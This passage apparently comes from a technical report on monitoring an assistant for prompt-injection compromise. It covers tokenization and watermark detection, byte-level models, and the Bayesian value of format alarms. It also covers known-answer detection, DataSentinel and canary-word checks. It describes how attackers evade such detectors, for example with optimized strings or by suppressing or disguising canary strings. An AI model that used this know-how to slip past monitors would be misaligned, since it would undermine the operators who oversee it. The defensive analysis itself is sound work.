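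A watermark's signal depends on how much choice the model had. It is clear in a long essay but weak in a short answer, a fixed fact or a piece of code. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in somebody else's text, there may be too few changes to detect the watermark.

In KGW, an older and simpler method, the software uses the key and the previous token at each step to divide the vocabulary into a preferred half and the rest, then raises the raw scores of the preferred tokens. The detector receives only the finished text, but it needs the tokens to repeat each division, count the preferred tokens, and calculate z with p₀ = 0.5.

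### How retokenization loses the signal

The detector must therefore turn the text back into tokens. This step, called retokenization, may not recover the tokens the model produced. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "nobody" as two tokens, "no" and "body", while the tokenizer turns the finished word into the single token "nobody". The table follows this word through an invented text, "was nobody home yesterday", in which the model chose only preferred tokens.

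| Token generated | Preferred? | Token recovered | Preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | yes | was | yes |
| no | yes | nobody | no |
| body | yes | | |
| home | yes | home | no |
| yesterday | yes | yesterday | yes |

The software found five preferred tokens out of five, but the detector finds two out of four, the number expected by chance. The error also affects "home", even though that token is unchanged, because the division of the vocabulary depends on the previous token, which is now "nobody" instead of "body". The two sequences agree again by "yesterday", so the error affects only nearby tokens.

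Yan and Murawaki measured how often this happens by generating 1,000 texts of each length with three models: Llama 2 in English, Swallow in Japanese and Qwen2.5 in Chinese. Among texts of 25 tokens, between 3.9% and 8.7% contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. At 400 tokens, the figures were 53.0% for Llama 2, 34.2% for Swallow and 66.4% for Qwen2.5. But mismatched tokens made up less than 0.5% of all tokens at that length. (Some of Llama 2's mismatches came from special markers for the start and end of a text, which other settings might avoid.)

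A watermark detector can tolerate some mismatches between the recovered tokens and the generated ones, because it adds up evidence from hundreds of tokens. A check that required an exact match would raise a false alarm on about half of 400-token texts from an unmodified Llama 2 model.

Many mismatches are temporary. A token can disrupt how the text is divided until the next few tokens complete the word in the usual way. More than 80% of potential mismatches disappeared this way with Swallow and Qwen2.5, compared with only about 9% with Llama 2. When a token causes a mismatch, Yan and Murawaki's software therefore generates two more tokens with Llama 2, or ten with the other models, before attempting a repair. If the mismatch is still there, the software goes back and chooses a different token.

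The repair helped slightly. On Llama 2, it raised the average strength of one version of KGW from 7.58 to 7.73 but did not change how well the detector separated marked from unmarked texts. The largest gain was for a watermark that, like Claude's, changes only the source of randomness. After an attacker had replaced about 40% of the tokens, the detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one in 88.0% of pairs with the repair and 84.3% without it. Yan and Murawaki attribute the small gains to the rarity of mismatched tokens.

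### A watermark on bytes

Using the wrong tokenizer is a much bigger problem for a detector. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) compares six tokenizers. Qwen2.5's keeps "watermark" as one token, Pythia's splits it into two and TinyLlama's into three. All six keep "model" as one token, but each gives it a different ID, so tokenizers that split the text identically still lead to different divisions of the vocabulary.

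Wang and Li took watermarked texts and replaced only the detector's tokenizer. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, KGW's detection rate fell from 99.6% to about 1.5%, and SynthID's from 100% to 0.6%. The watermark was still in the text, but these detectors did no better than chance. Trying all six tokenizers in turn raised the false alarm rate to almost 6% for most methods, because each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. Stricter thresholds can lower that rate, but they make real watermarks harder to detect. The search also fails if the right tokenizer is not among the candidates.

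ByteMark avoids this by defining the pattern on the bytes of the finished text. Wang and Li introduce the idea with a toy version that uses letters. The key and the last four letters of the text determine which letters are preferred next. To score a token such as "tea", the software checks each letter in turn, moving the four-letter window along by one each time. If "t" and "a" are preferred but "e" is not, the score is 2/3. The software boosts the tokens with the highest scores, and the model chooses among whole tokens as usual. The detector checks the published text letter by letter in the same way, so it doesn't need the token boundaries.

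The full method gives each byte a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the key and up to eight preceding bytes. A token's score is the average over its bytes. In ordinary text the numbers average 0.5, so for m distinct combinations of a byte and its context, with an average of u, the detector calculates

z = √(12m) × (u − 0.5).

For example, if m is 1,000 and u is 0.53, z is about 3.3. The average is only slightly above 0.5, but with so many bytes it is unlikely to be due to chance.

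ByteMark detected about 99.5% of marked texts, whichever model had written them. In another experiment, three models with different tokenizers each wrote part of one text. A KGW detector found the signal only in the part written with its own tokenizer, while ByteMark's detector found it in all three. ByteMark slowed generation to 97.4% of normal speed in a test with a three-billion-parameter model.

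The models in these experiments were small and several years old. One detector could check texts from any provider only if all providers used the same secret key, and a leak would compromise the watermark for all of them. Still, the results support defining a check's pattern on something the text itself contains, such as letters or bytes, when the monitor will see only the finished text. The library's CEDAR rule already does this.

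A sampling watermark would be useful in the CEDAR check only if the library feared that somebody had replaced the model. A substitute running on other software would normally lack the watermark or carry one made with a different key. But a hijacked assistant would still produce watermarked replies, just as it would still follow an enforced format. Even for detecting a replacement, the signal in one short reply about opening hours would probably be too weak, so the library would have to combine many replies.

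## Models trained to see characters or bytes

The library could also look for a model that receives the letters of a text. A character-aware model keeps its subword tokens and gets extra information about their spelling, while a byte-level model uses no subword tokens.

Researchers often compare such models on CUTE, a benchmark that Edman, Schmid and Fraser published in 2024. Its 14 tasks include spelling a word out, checking whether it contains a given letter, and inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. For example, a model told to add an x after every r in "library" should answer "librxarxy". Other tasks apply the same operations to the words of a sentence, which helps researchers tell whether a model struggles with letters or with the operation itself.

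EXECUTE (2025) extends CUTE to other languages. Some subword models score almost 100% on its Amharic part, although they saw hardly any Amharic in training. Edman and Fraser (2026) suggest in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that this is because tokenizers typically have no merges for the Amharic script, so these models already process it byte by byte.

### Adding spelling to a subword model

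The smallest change is to the training text. StochasTok first tokenizes a text in the usual way. It then picks a token at random and replaces it with two tokens from the vocabulary that join to form it, if any exist. By default it tries this about once for every ten tokens.

In the toy vocabulary used earlier to explain BPE, "lowest" is normally split into low + est (14, 12). A random split can turn it into lo + w + est (13, 3, 12) or low + es + t (14, 11, 8). The surrounding text stays the same, so the model can learn that token 14 stands for the same string as 13 followed by 3. It can learn from further splits that token 13 consists of l and o.

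Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *STOCHASTOK*, trained a 50-million-parameter model this way, then trained it further, with ordinary tokenization, on word games such as finding the option that starts with "mo" or has the most n's. It soon answered almost every question correctly, while a model that had seen only ordinary tokens scored much lower. The gap on CUTE was similar, and results on general language benchmarks were no worse.

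Developers can also apply the method to an existing model. GPT-2 learned the games much better after 7,000 extra training steps with random splits, while the same number of steps with ordinary tokens made no difference. The splits lengthen the training text by at most 10%, and the finished model can use its normal tokenizer at normal speed. But all the models were tiny by current standards, and although the splits made letter skills easier to learn, the models still had to practise the games before they could play them.

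*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* leaves the tokens whole and adds their letters to the embedding. Besides the usual list of values for each token, the model learns one for each of the 256 possible bytes. For every token, it adds up the lists for the first 16 bytes, after adjusting each one for its position so that "tea" and "eat" give different sums. The final embedding is

embedding = ½ × (token's own list + scaled sum of its byte lists).

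In a model with about 800 million parameters, this raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version could reverse a single word, and both usually wrote it forwards instead.

The method adds negligible computation, and it reduced the computation needed to reach a given prediction error by about 8%. Most of this benefit may have little to do with spelling, because giving each token the letters of a random other token lowered the error by 0.011, compared with 0.015 for the correct letters. So far, the method requires training a model from scratch, which a library cannot do.

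Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, replaces the learned list for each token with a fixed code. The code has one slot for every combination of a byte and a position within the token, and a token fills the slots that match its spelling. A single learned layer converts the code into an embedding. If two tokens of L bytes differ at k positions, the similarity of their codes is

similarity = (L − k) / L,

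where 1 means identical. "Separate" and "seperate" score 7/8, while "run" and "RUN" score 0, because capital and small letters are different bytes. In ordinary models, the embeddings closest to "run" are mostly the same word with a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark.

Shravan trained 124-million-parameter models with and without the code, then tested them on 110 pairs of prompts that differed by one typing error. The most probable next token stayed the same in 55.5% of pairs with the code and 47.3% without it. The model with the code also tended to repeat invented words such as "kronekticus" correctly, while the ordinary model broke them up. That could help with checks that require a random key, but Shravan only looked at examples. The code made training steps take 1.2% longer. It also gives similarly spelled words such as "compute" and "commute" similar initial embeddings, which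 later layers have to separate.

These two kinds of embedding change only the model's input, so the library's assistant would still have to choose a whole token that begins with D.

### Why byte-level models group bytes into patches

A byte-level model can generate the D at the start of the third sentence as a separate step, selecting it from 256 possible bytes before generating the rest of the word. It must still produce a sensible sentence that starts with D.

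The drawback is that these models need more steps to process the same text. The tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a recent family of open models, averages 4.35 bytes per token in English, so a model that takes one step per byte needs more than four times as many steps. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio of 8,192 bytes to about 1,732 tokens. The increase is even larger for attention, the part of a model that passes information between positions in the text. Its computation grows with the number of pairs of positions, and four times as many positions make about 16 times as many pairs.

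Many byte-level models therefore group bytes into patches, which are often about as long as a subword token. In *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a small network reads the bytes, and a boundary predictor decides where each patch ends. The values for the last byte of each patch go to a large network, which runs only once per patch. A second small network uses the result to write the next patch byte by byte and predicts when to end it.

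Developers set patch boundaries in different ways. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) bases them on how hard the next byte is to predict. H-Net learns them during training, with a target such as six bytes per patch, and Dang and colleagues raise that target gradually from 5 to 6.5. Bolmo is trained to reproduce the boundaries of a subword tokenizer. When processing a prompt, it uses the next byte to decide where a patch ends, so it can end one after "flower" in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers".

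Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo from Olmo 3 7B, an existing subword model. They first froze the large network and trained the new parts on 9.8 billion tokens of text to reproduce the original model's behaviour. They then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical training budget. The training data included 75 million tokens of exercises like those in CUTE, but none of the test questions.

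Edman and Fraser report that Bolmo scored 78.6% on CUTE, compared with 72.9% for the equivalent subword model. BLT, trained on bytes from the start, scored only 54.1%, so a model that reads bytes can still be bad at handling letters.

### What patches cost in accuracy

To find out why, Edman and Fraser trained small models that differed in how many layers processed bytes and how many processed word-sized patches. They then trained each model on 12 of the CUTE tasks, with 500 exercises per task. One version of this training used only the exercises, and the other mixed them with ordinary text so that they made up 1% of the data. The table shows CUTE scores for models with 24 layers, and how fast they generate text compared with the pure byte model.

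| Model | Exercises only | Exercises mixed with text | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 layers on bytes | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.00 |
| 6 byte layers spread among 18 word layers | 91.8% | 44.3% | 1.87 |
| 1 byte layer, then 18 word layers, then 5 byte layers | 92.0% | 17.8% | 1.87 |
| Subword model | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.62 |

The arrangement with 18 word layers in one block most closely resembles Bolmo and BLT. After mixed training, which is closer to how developers train a general-purpose model, this arrangement did worse than the subword model. Spreading out the byte layers gave much better results at the same speed.

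Even the pure byte model did poorly on some tasks after mixed training. It joined separated letters into a word correctly 86.4% of the time, but inserted letters correctly only 33.6% of the time and swapped them correctly only 25.3% of the time. It swapped whole words correctly even less often, 21.7% of the time, so much of the difficulty seems to come from swapping itself.

A comparison of 12-layer models suggests that patches do harm mainly through attention. A model with ten word layers averaged 0.1% over the two kinds of training. When attention in those ten layers worked on bytes instead, the average rose to 44.0%. Changing the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, in the same way raised it to only 2.6%. The pure byte model reached 62.6%.

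All these models were small and trained only on English. Edman and Fraser see signs that some of the patched models may catch up with more training, but their experiments cannot settle this.

### One large model before and after conversion

In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that every leading language model still used subword tokens. The best evidence on what a larger model gains from bytes comes from *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026), in which Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B to read bytes. They deleted all the merged tokens from its byte-level BPE vocabulary, reducing it from 248,320 entries to 384, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The new model does not group bytes into patches, so it takes one step for every byte.

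It then needed more training to read and write this way. In the first stage, it learned to connect characters and words with their bytes from dictionary entries and conversations written by the original model. In the second, it trained mostly on Wikipedia text. The two stages took 178.6 hours on eight H200 processors. The model predicted English text as well as the original within the first 100 steps, but took until the end of training to catch up in Chinese.

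Zhang and colleagues ran both models on the same graphics card with the same serving software. The table shows average scores on letter and character tasks, with and without written reasoning before the answer. They did not run EXECUTE with reasoning.

| Benchmark | Original | Byte-level | Original, with reasoning | Byte-level, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE (English) | 75.2% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
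| EXECUTE, English part | 76.0% | 83.2% | not tested | not tested |
| EXECUTE, Chinese part | 81.6% | 93.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues' own Chinese tasks | 54.4% | 64.0% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

On CUTE, turning on reasoning improved the original model's performance more than converting it to a byte-level model did. But reasoning used hundreds to thousands of tokens per question, while the byte-level model answered directly.

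The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results without reasoning:

| Task | Original | Byte-level |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word out (CUTE) | 100% | 100% |
| Check whether a word contains a letter (CUTE) | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Delete a letter (CUTE) | 67.5% | 82.8% |
| Replace a letter (CUTE) | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Insert a letter (CUTE) | 21.2% | 44.2% |
| Swap letters (CUTE) | 11.0% | 22.5% |
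| Count a character (Chinese) | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| Find a character's position (Chinese) | 22.0% | 35.0% |
| Name the character at a position (Chinese) | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Reverse a string (Chinese) | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The original model spelled every word correctly but could not use the spelling well in a single pass, and it inserted letters correctly in only about a fifth of cases. Changing the model to read bytes roughly doubled its success rate at inserting and swapping letters, but it still failed more than half the time.

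The byte-level model also remained weak at counting and finding positions without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored 100% on the three Chinese counting and position tasks and 93% on reversing strings, while the original model scored 93% to 96% on the Chinese tasks and 59% on reversal. The counting and position errors therefore come mostly from having to answer without reasoning first.

Reasoning did not always help the byte-level model. On CUTE, its reasoning hit the length limit in 43 of 100 attempts at deleting words and 53 of 100 at comparing spellings, compared with 36 and 33 for the original model. Its score for comparing spellings fell to 48%, compared with 67% for the original.

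### What the conversion damaged

Without reasoning, the two models did about equally well on mathematics, programming and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The byte-level model lost 4.7 points on a Chinese exam and also lost some of its knowledge about Chinese characters. Its accuracy at picking a character with the same pronunciation as another fell from 96.5% to 57.5%, and its accuracy at counting the strokes in a character fell from 63% to 47%. Each Chinese character had become a sequence of bytes, usually three, and the model had to relearn what it knew about the character. Reasoning did not close these gaps. With reasoning, the byte-level model got 34% of stroke counts right, while the original got 69%.

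The damage was worse in languages other than Chinese and English, the only two in the new training data. Zhang and colleagues gave both models three small tasks in each of 22 languages. Without reasoning, the byte-level model copied a sentence perfectly in all 22 languages. But it wrote acceptable translations and answers in only 11, compared with 21 for the original model. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". A reply like this could pass a format check that only required the assistant to copy a code.

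The byte-level model is also much slower. Both models took about the same number of steps per second, but the original produced about five English characters per step, compared with about one for the byte-level model. English output fell from 115.4 characters per second to 24.3, and Chinese output from 33.1 to 7.7. At these speeds, a 350-character library reply would take about 14 seconds instead of 3. Reading a Chinese prompt of 65,536 bytes took 29.57 seconds instead of 4.52. An added component that drafts several bytes at once could recover much of the speed on larger hardware, but it did not fit on the card used for the comparison.

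Writing symbols byte by byte creates another source of errors. When the software picks bytes at random, it can begin a symbol correctly and then choose a wrong later byte. In an earlier pilot model, this turned a multiplication sign into a different symbol. A mask can block invalid byte sequences, but not a valid sequence for the wrong symbol. In one test, a faulty mask lagged a step behind the model and turned nearly all the output into replacement characters, and the team at first believed the model had not learned to write Chinese. The letters in CEDAR take one byte each, so they avoid this problem, but a rule that required ∀ could still run into it.

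### Better with letters, worse at following instructions

The converted model got better at handling letters but worse at following format instructions. On IFEval without reasoning, the original met 87.4% of individual instructions under strict scoring and the byte-level model met 83.3%, so failures rose by about a third. The share of prompts in which the model met every instruction fell from 81.9% to 76.2%. With reasoning, the two models performed nearly the same, meeting 91.6% and 91.8% of individual instructions.

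Zhang and colleagues think the loss is partly due to a lack of instruction-following training after the conversion, but they did not test this. Answers that failed to stop may also have contributed, since the byte-level model reached the length limit on 22 of the 541 prompts and the original on 5. If all 17 extra cases failed because of this, they would account for about 3 of the 5.7 points lost in prompt-level accuracy. The paper reports only overall IFEval scores, so the model may have improved on rules about letters and lost more on other rules.

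In live use, the byte-level model ignored a style guide in its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. This is especially relevant to the library because the CEDAR rule is also in the system prompt.

Seeing bytes makes it easier for a model to control the first letter of a sentence, but obeying a rule about first letters also takes planning, keeping count and following instructions. Those skills can improve without changing the tokenizer, as they apparently did when Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on watermark instructions.

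None of these studies measures how often an intact byte-level model fails a format check, or how often a compromised one passes. The IFEval comparison is the closest evidence, but it covers one model, tested once, mostly on instructions that don't concern letters.

The library's invented test results show how the two effects could nearly cancel out. Of the 36 failures, 25 came from conflicting requests and 11 may have involved letters. Suppose a byte-level model eliminated all 11 but failed a third more often for other reasons, as the converted model did on IFEval without reasoning. The library would then have about 33 false alarms instead of 36, and its assistant would be much slower.

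## What a missed format says about compromise

Format monitoring is based on the inference that a model which breaks the format rule is probably compromised. This inference depends on an intact model almost never breaking the rule. In the library's invented tests, the assistant broke it in 36 of 200 replies to harmless e-mails. At that rate, an alarm does not establish that the model is compromised, but it can still raise the probability of compromise, and the staff can calculate by how much.

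### From a miss to a probability

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply to odds. If one reply in 1,000 comes from a compromised model, the odds of compromise are 1 to 999. After a miss, they become

odds after the miss = odds before the miss × P(miss if compromised) / P(miss if intact).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the two kinds of model miss the format, and its denominator is the baseline failure rate. Odds of *o* to 1 correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

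Suppose that one reply in 1,000 comes from a compromised model, and that a compromised model misses the format 99% of the time. Of a million replies, 1,000 then come from a compromised model, and 990 of those raise an alarm. The table shows the results for three baseline failure rates.

| Baseline failure rate | Likelihood ratio | True alarms per million replies | False alarms per million replies | Probability of compromise after an alarm |
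|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.1% | 2.2 | 990 | 450,549 | 0.2% |
| 1.7% | 58 | 990 | 16,983 | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 9,900 | 990 | 100 | 91% |

The first two rates are one minus GPT-5.4's detection rates on ICWBench for preferred initials (54.9%) and acrostics (98.3%). They are only illustrations, because those detection rates do not measure exact compliance. The third rate is invented.

In the first case the alarm is almost worthless, since it only doubles a very small probability of compromise and goes off for nearly half of all replies. The second case is more misleading, because about 17 of every 18 alarms are false even though the model follows the rule 98.3% of the time. Even with the 99% compliance that Vasileva found for bullet lists, the probability of compromise after an alarm would be only about 9%.

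An alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the baseline failure rate is below about 0.1%, which is also the assumed share of compromised replies. In general, if nearly every compromised model fails a check, intact models must fail it less often than compromise occurs, so rarer attacks require a lower baseline failure rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a 2026 re-evaluation of detectors for planted instructions, similarly argues that a detector screening everything an AI agent reads will see far more harmless material than attacks, so its performance at very low false alarm rates matters most.

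The assumed share matters as much as the likelihood ratio. If the library knew that one in 20 e-mails now contained a planted instruction, a miss at the 1.7% rate would raise the probability of compromise to about 75%. The assumption that a compromised model misses the format 99% of the time matters less. If it missed only half the time, the 5.5% in the table would fall to 2.9%. A compromised model may still follow the rule, so a pass does not prove that the model is intact.

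For the reply with a T in third place, the library's overall failure rate of 18% gives a likelihood ratio of 5.5 and a probability of compromise of about 0.5%. But 25 of the 36 failures came from e-mails with conflicting requests, and this e-mail had none. If those 25 were the only e-mails with such requests, the other 175 had 11 failures, a rate of 6.3%, which raises the probability to about 1.6%. The same T is therefore stronger evidence of compromise in reply to an ordinary question than in reply to a request for a table.

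### Why three misses may count as one

The staff might run the same e-mail through the assistant three times. If it misses every time, and the misses are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. At the 1.7% rate, three misses multiply the odds of compromise by

(0.99 / 0.017)³ ≈ 197,000,

which raises the probability from 0.1% to 99.5%.

But the misses may share a cause. Suppose a rule requires each reply to spell out the name of the branch the visitor asks about, and the assistant cannot spell one of the names. It fails on every e-mail about that branch and on no others. Its failure rate is still 1.7%, but an e-mail that produces one miss will produce three. The chance that an intact model misses three times is therefore 1.7%, instead of about 0.0005%. If a compromised model that misses once also keeps missing, three misses multiply the odds of compromise by only about 58, the same as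 one miss, and the probability of compromise stays at 5.5%.

The evidence is much weaker if even a small proportion of misses share a cause. Suppose a tenth of the misses come from e-mails that always make the assistant fail, and the rest occur at random. An intact model then misses three times in slightly more than 0.17% of cases, nearly always because of such an e-mail. The three misses multiply the odds of compromise by less than 600, which brings its probability to a little over a third.

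Many of the innocent causes in the library's tests would persist on a second run. For example, a visitor who wants a table would still want one. If the software uses greedy decoding, the second run will normally produce the same reply, so it provides no new evidence.

Different detectors may be less likely to fail together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, ran five detectors on 2,707 harmless texts from web pages, e-mails and messages, and on 991 texts from attacks on AI agents that browse the web. The detectors' false alarm rates add up to 1.71%, and 1.70% of the harmless texts were flagged by at least one detector, so two detectors hardly ever flagged the same harmless text. No harmless text was flagged by a majority of the detectors, so agreement among them was much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm. But a majority flagged only 5.9% of the attacks.

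Running many checks creates a problem if a single miss is enough to raise the alarm. In the same study, the combination of five detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of individual user comments and issue reports. The web pages contained 6.7 of these on average, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 15.5%.

A shared cause would lower this figure, because the false alarms would cluster on fewer pages. Shared causes therefore make false alarms less common than independence predicts when the monitor acts on the first miss, but more common when it waits for several.

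### Checks based on a secret key

Known-answer detection asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring an untrusted text. A missing key indicates an attack only if the model nearly always repeats the key when the text is harmless. The library's monitor relies on the same unstated assumption.

Liu and colleagues designed DataSentinel, a version of this check, to make the premise true. The detector uses a separate model from the one that does the application's work, and they train this model to be easier to hijack. When its input contains a planted instruction, the model readily obeys it and omits the key.

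The training alternates between an attacker and the detector. First, software searches for a string to place between a harmless text and a planted instruction. The string should make the application's model obey the instruction while the detector's model still repeats the key. Training then adjusts the detector's model to minimise

β × (loss on harmless texts) − (loss on attacked texts).

The loss is low when the model gives the key a high probability, so the first term rewards repeating the key after a harmless text and the second rewards dropping it after an attack. The constant β, which is 1 by default, sets the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. Three rounds were enough, and training took about three hours in total on one graphics card.

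The increased vulnerability helps because a detector that resists planted instructions can miss them. Liu and colleagues used two models trained to resist such instructions for known-answer detection. Neither raised any false alarms, but they missed 99% and 95% of attacks optimised to evade the detector. The models ignored the planted instruction and repeated the key, so the check passed. In 4% to 5% of these missed cases, the same model did carry out the planted instruction when it performed the application's task. Whether a model obeys an instruction depends on what else its prompt asks for, so its behaviour in a separate check only imperfectly predicts its behaviour in the application.

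The main tests covered seven tasks, such as summarising and spotting spam, with 100 harmless texts each. Ordinary known-answer detection wrongly flagged 1% of the texts for spam detection and 5% to 10% for each other task. DataSentinel wrongly flagged one text out of 700 and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. When an attacker adapted the whole text to the detector, DataSentinel missed up to 6% of attacks on six of the tasks, but 87% on the seventh, where the application had to judge the sentiment of one text and the attacker wanted it to judge another. An attacker can change the result there without planting an instruction, which leaves the detector's model with no planted instruction to follow.

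### Does copying the key depend on tokenization?

The key in these experiments was DGDSGHN. A tokenizer will probably split such a string into several short tokens, but as with any fixed string, the model can copy them from the prompt without knowing their letters. Tokenization could still cause some errors. The pieces form an unfamiliar sequence, and a model might swap two of them or drift towards a more common string. (People make such errors too. The paper prints the key as DGDSGHN in one place and DGDSGNH in another, a difference that the detector would count as a missing key.)

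The results suggest that the surrounding text matters more than tokenization. With the same model, key and tokenizer, the false alarm rate varied from 1% to 10% depending on the task. If the model were unable to copy the key, it should have failed about equally often on all the tasks. Training then almost eliminated false alarms without changing the tokenizer.

Liu and colleagues varied many settings of DataSentinel but not the key, so their experiments cannot rule out a smaller effect of tokenization. By default, they also used the same key for training and testing. The near-zero false alarm rate may therefore partly reflect training on that particular key, which an operator would have to replace if it leaked. Running the same harmless texts with a few dozen different keys would show how much the choice of key matters.

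### The same detectors on other texts

Two later studies tested both detectors on other kinds of material. The *WAInjectBench* texts were mostly short, but *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used papers, résumés, code changes and e-mail threads thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long. In its attacks, the planted instruction pretended to come from somebody in authority, such as an IT administrator.

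The table combines the published error rates with the earlier assumption that one text in 1,000 contains an attack. The rates for the original tests are averages over the seven tasks for NeuralExec, an attack that optimises the text around the planted instruction.

| Material | Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks flagged | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
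| Original tests | Known-answer detection | 7.4% | 91.3% | 12 | 1.2% |
| Original tests | DataSentinel | 0.14% | 99.9% | 700 | 41% |
| Web texts | Known-answer detection | 0.11% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Web texts | DataSentinel | 1.08% | 18.2% | 17 | 1.7% |
| Long e-mail threads | Known-answer detection | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Long e-mail threads | DataSentinel | 77% | 86% | 1.1 | 0.1% |

On long e-mail threads, known-answer detection caught every attack, but it also flagged every harmless thread. An alarm there has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability of an attack. On web texts, the model almost always repeated the key, even when the text contained an attack, and the few alarms were all false. The detector was useless on both kinds of text, but the detection rate alone would have made it look perfect on the e-mail threads, and the false alarm rate alone would have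 made it look nearly perfect on the web texts.

DataSentinel also did much worse outside its original tests. It flagged between 54% and 100% of the harmless documents in *LongPIBench*, depending on their type. On the e-mails and messages in *WAInjectBench*, which are closer to what the library receives, it flagged 12 of 31 attacks and 6 of 173 harmless texts. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 11, which would raise a 0.1% probability of an attack to about 1.1%.

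*LongPIBench* does not establish why harmless long documents cause so many missing keys. The paper also tests checking the documents segment by segment, but the detectors still had to trade false alarms against missed attacks. The key and the instruction to repeat it are a tiny part of a prompt with tens of thousands of tokens, so the model may lose track of them. If so, the cause is the amount of other text, and a key that is easier to spell would not help.

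Harmless texts can also contain instructions. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, describe a writing assistant that consults a grammar tool and receives the advice "use active voice for clarity", an instruction that serves the user's purpose. They argue that existing detectors tend to treat all instructions as attacks, and they train a classifier to distinguish instructions that conflict with the task from those that support it. The library's visitors often give instructions, such as asking for an answer in one line. A detector's model that has learned to follow any instruction it reads may well answer such a visitor instead of repeating the key. The missing key would then correctly show that the e-mail contained an instruction, but not that anyone was attacking the library.

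### Canary words

All the checks so far raise an alarm when the model omits something it should have written. A canary word, by contrast, is a random string in the model's hidden instructions that no normal answer should contain, so its presence in an answer suggests that somebody has made the model reveal those instructions.

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the canary checks of two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff. They wrote 11 groups of 1,000 prompts that made an assistant based on GPT-3.5 reveal its instructions. Vigil's canary check caught none of these leaks, and Rebuff's caught no more than 1% in any group. The assistant had revealed its instructions without the canary word.

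Gakh and Bahsi suggest that the model did not treat the canary word as part of its instructions. In both tools the word came before the instructions, inside special symbols, and Vigil's symbols resemble those programmers use to mark comments. Moving Vigil's canary word into the middle of the instructions did not improve detection. Gakh and Bahsi then added a line to Rebuff's instructions telling the model that the word was a secret, to be included only if somebody asked for its instructions. Detection rose to an average of 72%, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the type of prompt.

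This improvement came from explaining what the string was for. The string was still random, so difficulty in copying it can explain few of the original failures. As with known-answer detection, the model's understanding of the task seems to have mattered more than how the tokenizer split the string.

A canary word is very unlikely to appear by chance. Rebuff's has eight characters with 16 possibilities each, or about 4.3 billion combinations. False alarms are more likely to come from a model that outputs the canary word without being asked to. Gakh and Bahsi also tested a combination of detectors that raised an alarm whenever the improved canary check did. The combination wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, so the canary check's false alarm rate was at most 1.6%, and its likelihood ratio was at least 45 on average.

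### Missing patterns and unexpected patterns

Low compliance causes opposite errors in the two kinds of check. If a missing pattern triggers the alarm, an intact model that follows the rule badly causes false alarms, which the library's staff will notice quickly because they have to deal with them. If an unexpected pattern triggers the alarm, an intact model only has to leave the string out, which requires no spelling, counting or planning. But if a manipulated model fails to copy the string, the check misses the attack and nobody notices. The phrases that ICML hid in papers have the same weakness.

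An alarm from an unreliable check for a missing pattern is weak evidence of compromise, because intact models set it off so often. An unreliable canary check's alarm can still be strong evidence of a leak, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing leaked. The original versions of Vigil's and Rebuff's canary checks missed almost all of the 11,000 leaks. Even with a 72% detection rate, the absence of an alarm only reduces the odds of a leak to slightly more than a quarter of what they were.

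*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of alarm in CanaryRAG, a system that protects assistants that look up passages in a private document collection before they answer. An attacker may try to copy the collection by making the assistant recite these passages. CanaryRAG inserts canary strings into the passages and runs the model twice in parallel. The first run answers the user, and CanaryRAG raises an alarm if a canary string appears. The second run receives the user's request plus an instruction to reveal the strings, and CanaryRAG raises an alarm if too many are missing, because the request may contain an order to suppress or disguise them.

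The second run raised detection only from 98.2% to 99.2% against attackers who didn't know about the canary strings, but from 51.8% to 94.1% against those who tried to suppress the strings and from 23.4% to 95.6% against those who tried to disguise them. It also nearly doubles the computation.

Since the second run depends on the model's compliance, it could cause false alarms. Xie and colleagues note that models generate text partly at random, so they usually allow one string to be missing. An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose there are four strings and an intact model copies each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. If all four are required, the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If one may be missing, it falls to

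1 − (0.98⁴ + 4 × 0.98³ × 0.02) ≈ 0.2%.

The tolerance helps only if the strings fail separately. A model that refuses to reveal anything will omit all four.

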